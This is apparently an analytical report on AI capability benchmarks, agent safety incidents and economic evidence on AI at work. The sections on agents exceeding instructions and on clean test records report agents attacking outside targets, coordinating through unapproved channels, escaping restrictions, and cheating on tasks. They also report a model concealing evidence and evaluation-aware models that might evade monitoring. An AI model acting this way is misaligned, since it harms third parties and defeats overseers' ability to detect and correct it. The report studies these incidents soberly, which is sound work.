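The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a k of about 0.58 and a 90% horizon of about seven minutes on the same curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

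The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and writes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph with that standard does not address reliability at all. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Both points hold, because the success rate chosen barely affects the rate of improvement but greatly affects the length of task that a firm could safely hand over.

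A system with a 50% success rate can also be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A user who could learn which tasks fell into each group would get more out of the system than they would expect from the average.

### The series and its doubling times

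| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
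| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | Not reported |

The first five rows come from Time Horizon 1.1, the revised task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The last row comes from a newer suite with longer and more open-ended tasks, which METR presented on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its figure is taken from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. It is not strictly comparable with the others, because changing the tasks can change a model's horizon even when the model stays the same. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% in the January revision. METR attributes the January changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise in the runs,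 and a smaller share to its new testing software.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. The January fit gave doubling times of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024 (109 days under the old suite). Later estimates fall within this range. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 4.2 months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for METR's November update.

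These seemingly small differences compound over time. The table below projects each trend two years forward from a horizon of one work week.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 3.7 | 13-fold | 13 work weeks |
| 4 months (later readings) | 6 | 64-fold | 64 work weeks |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 8.2 | 295-fold | 295 work weeks |

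On the slowest trend, AI systems would succeed half the time at projects that would take one person three months. On the fastest, they would succeed half the time at projects that would take one person nearly six years. These project lengths differ 22-fold, although both trends are fitted to the same data and differ mainly in the year the fit begins.

The shape of the curve can't yet show whether progress is about to slow down. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It did not adopt an S-shaped curve, because the early part of an S looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Both a scaling optimist and someone who expects a plateau in 2028 would predict an unbroken trend for 2026.

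### Why long horizons are hard to measure

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy Lee (2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Its interval runs from 5 to 66 hours because it failed too few tasks to put much of an upper limit on the estimate.

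The data on human times are also weakest for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January suite that would take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin makes a broader criticism of the human data, calling the sample of people exceedingly small and biased. An error that inflated every human time by the same factor would raise the horizons without affecting the doubling time, but an error that grew with task length would distort both, and most of the times for the longest tasks are estimates.

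GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in mid-2026, exposed another problem. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In its evaluation of the model, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts:

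| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for estimating how much honest work a user would get, but it may understate ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its rivals. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the 11-hour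 figure may partly reflect METR's own wording.

### One scale for many tests

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%, or a good model from a superb one if both score 100%. The paper's solution, the Epoch Capabilities Index, links different tests through the models that took more than one of them. Suppose an easy test separates models A and B, and a hard test separates B and C. B's results on both tests make it possible to compare A with C, which neither test could do alone. With enough overlap, a single scale can cover models from 2023 to today.

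Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that on this index GPT-6 Astra scores 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. Astra leads in mathematics with 170, but Fable 5.1 outscores it in software engineering, 167 to 164. A single overall score doesn't show these differences, which matter for predicting which jobs or research tasks AI will affect first.

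Epoch AI estimates that the leading score has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives the rule of thumb that, among the models METR had tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon came with a gain of about five points. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4. Both rates are close to the later readings of METR's own trend.

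This agreement is only modest support for a doubling time of about four months. The conversion rule comes from the same models as METR's trend, and both measures rely heavily on software and other work that a machine can grade. The index's units also come from the statistical method, so a rise from 160 to 165 may not matter as much in practice as a rise from 130 to 135.

Epoch AI finds that progress on several measures of AI capability clearly sped up at about the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024. These models learn to work through a problem step by step before answering. Developers train them by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

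### Two benchmarks that did not last

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch AI launched that tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores are for slightly different sets of problems, because in the interim Epoch AI corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. These changes are far too small to explain the rise.

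ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of the doubts about present methods. It puts AI systems into unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation reports two scores for Astra from the same day in September: 62.7% with the standard software it uses to compare all developers, and 99.9% with software that includes OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view.

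Sarma and colleagues wanted to test whether improvements carry over to problems unlike anything in the training data. A rise from under 1% to 62.7% in six months should have surprised anyone who believed in a hard limit on generalisation. It weakens the most pessimistic view of capability, that today's approach is close to exhausted, but doesn't rule out a limit further on. Once a benchmark is public, developers can train for that type of problem even if they never see the test items. The 37-point difference between Astra's two scores also came from the software around the model.

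That software makes the question harder to settle, because the answer depends on what counts as "present methods". Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and automatic verification, and thinks this vindicates those who said that larger networks alone would not be enough. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, likewise observe that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs, but conclude that developers probably have more such techniques to find and that progress is more likely to continue than to plateau. Recent results suggest that larger networks and more data were not sufficient on their own, but no benchmark has yet shown where present methods stop if they include reasoning training and tools. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every score and still answer the capability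 question differently, so a planner should define "present methods" before looking at the evidence.

### What a test score leaves out

Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are self-contained, clearly specified and easy to mark automatically. Much paid work lacks these features. Witkin notes that METR acknowledges its tasks involve no other agents, rarely limit resources and seldom punish mistakes. METR also found that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

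Time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to them. A two-hour task in METR's suite is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, though an experienced employee might need far less time. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended its method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

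OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of the size of the gap. It estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore succeed about half the time on OpenAI tasks that take a person around two or three hours, compared with about a work week in METR's suite. Naam mentions an earlier estimate that experts familiar with a field may be up to ten times faster than METR's participants. Dividing a 40-hour horizon by ten gives four hours, so the participants' unfamiliarity with the field could account for most of the gap at the 50% success level.

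It explains less of the gap at higher reliability. Naam calculates that agents achieve 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He estimates that the horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and says the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Staff may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, these are real tasks in the field where AI agents are strongest, so the results are a reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job a firm can delegate.

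Success at OpenAI also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Several tests from late 2026 found similar unevenness outside the laboratories:

- The research firm SemiAnalysis tested models on realistic assignments in eleven fields, with a default limit of eight hours for each task. The best model completed 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. In one task, models had to find the relevant facts among about 2,000 files.
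- Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its index.
- METR's November update asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff did not find any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

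These results fit two forecasts. Judgement may be a lasting weakness of systems that learn from answers a machine can check, in which case scores in mathematics and code will stay ahead of performance on useful work. Or judgement may be at an earlier point on the same kind of curve. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also began near zero. The rate of improvement on judgement-heavy tasks over several generations of models would distinguish the two forecasts, but most of these tests are too new to show it. Such tasks are also harder to mark. On one subset of an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

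Time horizons also don't measure cost, so a system with a horizon of a week might still cost more than a person for work of that length. METR's newer measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an AI system stops being cheaper than a person for the same improvement. The Decoder reports that the six models METR tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300 in the contest to speed up the training of a small language model.

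Estimates of research feedback have the same limits. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the measure covers easily verified tasks and that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

### How far open models trail closed ones

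Benchmarks also provide evidence on access, because anyone can compare the best closed model with the best open-weight one. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In late September 2026, Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with a score of 58. According to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, just ahead of two other open models at 45 and 44.

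The open models therefore trailed by about 12 points. Three weeks earlier, when the leading closed models had scored 53, the gap would have been about seven. A lag in months is steadier and more useful for planning than a gap in points, which jumps whenever either side releases a model. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. If the lag were nine months, a government would have about nine months between the first appearance of a capability and the time when anyone could download it.

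Neither measure fully describes access. Open-weight models need expensive hardware to run at scale, and a developer may tune them to the benchmarks in the index. Access to the strongest closed models is also limited in ways their scores don't reflect. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of organisations, and the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon. The evidence from 2026 points to a position between the Government Office for Science's extremes, in which several competing open models are not far behind the frontier and the most capable systems are more tightly controlled.

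### Agents that exceeded their instructions

An AI agent can complete a task correctly and still break the limits set for it. In a benchmark called ShellBench, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta handled personal tasks involving emails, calendars and bills. They broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. About 10% of the attempts that produced a generally correct result also broke a safety requirement, which a test that checked only the result would have missed.

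Most of these lapses look like carelessness, such as overlooking a child who needs collecting from school. Several cases in 2026 were more serious, because agents took actions that nobody had authorised against systems outside the test:

- In July, OpenAI agents that were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated, and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack after communicating through a channel nobody had approved. It judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.
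- Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of them as early as April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).
- In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past a restriction on internet access. The company then paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools.

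Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. By November, Epoch AI was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The decision shows that a developer may shelve a release when its own tests go badly, but it is weak evidence of how often the model overstepped or whether its successor does so less.

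There is too little evidence to extrapolate from these cases, as one might from the time horizon, and conclude that more capable systems will be less obedient. One comparison seems to support that conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a pre-release GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated setting, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off for Astra. Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). But completing an attack takes both a tendency to overstep and the skill to succeed. If Sol tried just as often and failed more, the figures would reflect a difference in ability alone. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

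The real incidents have similar limitations as evidence. They happened mostly in cybersecurity evaluations, where developers ask agents to break into systems, and some of the barriers were faulty. An agent that attacks the wrong target in that setting may still behave well as an accountant's assistant. Nobody has published the number of comparable runs in which agents stayed within bounds, so the incidents don't show how often agents exceed them. The known cases may also be an undercount, because people find only the cases they look for. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, and some of Anthropic's cases went undisclosed for months.

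### Why a clean record would not settle the matter

METR found it encouraging that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misconduct fairly openly, and that OpenAI noticed, kept records and told METR. METR thinks this suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It partly credits OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its visible reasoning, since such training might teach a model to hide its intentions. The attack on Hugging Face began about two weeks after METR published this assessment. The attack weakens the case for relying on detection but doesn't refute METR's point, because noticing a tendency in the records is easier than stopping an attack in progress.

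METR says it could become more worried if future models show far fewer bad tendencies, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. In one incident that OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR also saw the model reason about being evaluated.

A small calculation shows how little a clean test might prove. Suppose a developer has retrained a misbehaving model, and a planner thinks there is an 80% chance that the repair is real and a 20% chance that the model has only learned to behave during tests. A repaired model would pass the next test 95% of the time, and an evasive one 90% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the repair is real is:

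(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81

The test has changed the planner's estimate by one percentage point. If evaluators had better tools that caught half of the evasive models, a pass would raise the estimate to about 88%. These probabilities are invented, but they show that how informative a pass is depends on how likely an evasive model is to fail. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

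The same reasoning applies if AI systems carry out the repairs. Automated researchers could try far more remedies than people can, which would help wherever a test measures the fault well. But trying many remedies will also turn up some that improve the test score without removing the fault, much as GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to pass tasks without solving them. More effort avoids this problem only if some of it goes into better tests. OpenAI's documented staff time on safety and alignment, a measure of effort rather than results, rose by 77% between January and September 2026.

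This record gives some support to LeCun's expectation that countermeasures will develop alongside AI. Developers stopped runs, delayed a release and invited outside investigators, and the failures so far have been recoverable. Yampolskiy's argument concerns systems so capable that one failure could not be undone, and no model in these tests is close to that capable. Evidence from present systems bears on his claim only if the methods that work on them keep working on much stronger ones. Those methods are most likely to stop working because a model can recognise when it is being tested, and METR has already seen signs of this ability.

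## Trials and statistics on AI at work

AI affects the economy only when it changes how much useful work people get done, which benchmarks do not measure. The direct evidence on diffusion comes from randomised trials, company records, business surveys and payrolls. Trials isolate the effect of AI best, but they are small and soon out of date. National statistics cover far more people, but they mix the effects of AI with those of interest rates, remote work and other changes.

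### Randomised trials with software developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a trial of AI tools that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The average task took two hours. Each developer listed tasks in advance, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

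The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had forecast even larger reductions, averaging 39% and 38% respectively. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain, but the trial clearly contradicts the speed-up the developers thought they had experienced.

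Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that it had little to add. The projects were also large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The subgroups are too small to show how much each cause contributed. Most of these causes would matter less to someone starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains in those settings.

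METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR worries mainly about who took part and which tasks they submitted.

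More developers than before refused to take part in METR's trial because they would have to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so refusing meant giving up less money. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer submits only the first seven, the measured saving is 10%. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

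METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the benefit, and calls them very weak evidence of how much the benefit has grown. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speed-up of about 20%, but only under assumptions that its author deliberately set on the high side. Finding people who will work without AI gets harder as AI becomes more useful. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole experiment, but even more of them might then refuse to take part.

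The 19% slowdown is weak evidence about how the next generation of models will perform. The time horizon METR measures grew about fivefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later, and Becker and colleagues warned that newer models might well speed up the same developers on the same projects. Some of the trial's findings may last longer. People can badly misjudge their own speed, and a better model does not automatically fix that. Unwritten knowledge will also remain an obstacle until someone writes it down or the AI can learn it on the job. A trial that tested two generations of models at once would be more useful for forecasting, because it would measure the improvement from one to the next.

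### One company's attempt to double its output

Researchers can use company records to follow people in their ordinary jobs for years, although nobody assigns the AI tools at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product.

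The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This raw figure includes the effects of every other change at the company. The study's preferred estimate, which compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues in the same months, is 1.46 times. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. Estimates of the average effect of adoption from other methods range from 14% to 42%, and the two lowest are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

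The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to reach the public target. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The increase looks like real activity, although He and colleagues cannot say how much the additional code was worth.

Human review did not keep up with the amount of code being written. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that figure would not show slower damage, such as code that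 nobody understands well enough to maintain.

The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a strong push from management, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. METR's first trial used old, large projects, so the age of the code may explain part of the apparent conflict between the two studies.

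### From written code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because people who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. The study covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. Its main measure of activity is the commit, a saved batch of related changes.

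| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by only 30%. The steepest fall in the table, from lines of code to files, is the least informative, because AI can write long code for a simple job. The falls after the commit matter more. Before a release, somebody has to check the changes, fit them into the product, test it and decide that it is ready. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that some bottlenecks are technical tasks that people still have to do because AI isn't good at them.

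Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the loss, because the 180% includes agents that work alone. Those agents cannot publish releases, so the study has no release figure for them. Without them, the comparison is between about 145% and 30%. The number of releases also doesn't measure what is in them. A team that keeps publishing once a month but puts twice as many features into each version would show no gain.

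The developers chose when to adopt the AI tools, perhaps just as they were starting a busy project and would have made more commits anyway. To check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, was followed by a lasting rise of about 23%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 109%, so the timing of adoption explains at most a modest part of that increase.

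From the pattern of losses, the study estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. In the growth models' formula with equal weights, an elasticity that low would limit the gain at a single stage to about 26%, however much the previous stage produced. The estimate applies to software production with today's division of labour, and would stop applying if AI took over the later stages too. It does not measure how well AI labour can replace computing power in research, which is a different pair of inputs.

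In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. A larger share of them fail to attract even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor or people need more time to discover them, and the data don't yet show which. The data also exclude software that firms write for their own use, where gains could be larger.

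Both studies found that the benefits grew over time, but their explanations differ. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth to better models. Among developers who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code within weeks of its launch, the effect stabilised under two successive models, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model stayed the same, showed no such rise. The study by He and colleagues found that output increased with accumulated use, but could not separate the effect of new models. When the researchers tested a made-up model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

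Forecasts of how fast AI's gains will spread depend on where the gains come from. If they come from better models, every existing user can benefit soon after a release. If they come from practice, each new firm must go through the same slow months of learning, and late adopters will stay behind for a while even with the best model available.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys businesses about AI. Until November 2025, it asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any" business function. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, the measured share of businesses using AI climbed gradually to about 10% under the old question and jumped to 17% under the new one. The jump came from the new wording, which also covered uses in areas such as marketing, administration and finance, rather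 than from a sudden rise in adoption.

A chart that joins the two series would therefore show a boom that didn't happen. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that the share stayed between 17% and 20% under the new question from December 2025 to May 2026. In August, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, a steady increase of about six percentage points a year.

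Firms' plans have predicted AI adoption reasonably well over short periods. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms said they would be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that adoption was in line with this by the end of June. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that in the winter of 2025–26 firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, and the actual figure was close to that.

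Measured adoption depends on what the survey counts. That winter, 18% of firms used AI, but because large firms use it more, the figure was 32% when weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was 50% to 60%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly half of US workers use AI, with or without their employer's involvement. These figures can support expectations of either fast or slow diffusion, so a forecast about adoption needs to name its measure.

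None of these figures measures how deeply firms use AI. Among adopters, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. An adoption survey would have counted that company as one AI user throughout the period.

### Young workers and the rival explanations

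Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between ChatGPT's release and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks a language model could do or speed up most.

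Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. It arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because of layoffs. More experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

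Interest rates also rose in 2022, which made firms cautious about hiring, but the estimate barely changes after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. It is then just under 18% for the most exposed fifth compared with the least exposed. The result also persists without technology firms, which had over-hired during the pandemic, and without computer occupations.

Remote work is a more serious rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Many of the jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, and employers may be less willing to train beginners they rarely see. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Exposure to AI seems to predict the fall in junior hiring when it is considered alone. When they estimate both effects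 together, the remote-work effect remains, while the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes a similar finding by the economist Joshua Mask that new workers earn less in occupations suited to remote work, while exposure to AI has no consistent negative effect.

The timing also favours remote work as an explanation. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot have started it. But the gap kept widening through mid-2026, and AI could have contributed later. The article's title suggests how the two causes could combine, with remote work splitting office jobs into separate, documented tasks that were easier to automate.

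Brynjolfsson and colleagues reach a different result when they adjust for remote work. The gap they find stays about as large, and it also appears in occupations that people cannot do from home. Their best evidence that AI is the cause comes from records of how people use Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mainly use Claude to do tasks for them, but not where they mainly use it as an assistant. A general preference for experienced staff would not produce that pattern.

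When the analysis adjusts for education, remote work and interest rates together, the gap falls to about 5% and is no longer statistically significant. This doesn't rule out an effect of AI, because the margin of error runs from a shortfall of about 20% to a surplus of about 10%, which includes both no effect and the original estimate. Adjusting for education could also remove part of the effect that the researchers want to measure, if AI is best at replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

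Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. A planner can reasonably conclude that hiring of young people in exposed occupations has weakened and that AI accounts for somewhere between none and most of the decline. Comparing firms that adopt AI with those that do not might narrow this range, but adopters may differ in other ways, and their rivals may cut hiring in anticipation.

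### The productivity J-curve

At the start of a J-curve, firms spend years reorganising and training staff. This takes up staff time, but national accounts record little of the result as investment, so measured productivity can stagnate or fall. Later, the firms benefit from the reorganisation without having to repeat it, and measured productivity rises quickly, giving the curve roughly the shape of a J.

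Two hypothetical economies show why early statistics cannot settle how AI will spread. In each, a fifth of firms use AI, and those firms employ a fifth of workers.

- In the slow economy, AI makes the adopters' staff 2% more productive, and nobody reorganises anything. National output rises by 0.4%.
- In the fast economy, AI makes staff 12% more productive, but the adopters have moved 9% of them from production to redesigning the work. Their output is 0.91 × 1.12 ≈ 1.02 times what it was, so national output again rises by about 0.4%.

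A few years later, the fast economy has finished reorganising and the staff have returned to production. If every firm has adopted AI by then, output is 12% higher. In the slow economy, universal adoption raises output by only 2%. If the early adopters in the fast economy had moved 15% of their staff out of production, their output would have fallen by about 5% before it rose, and the fast economy would at first have looked worse than the slow one.

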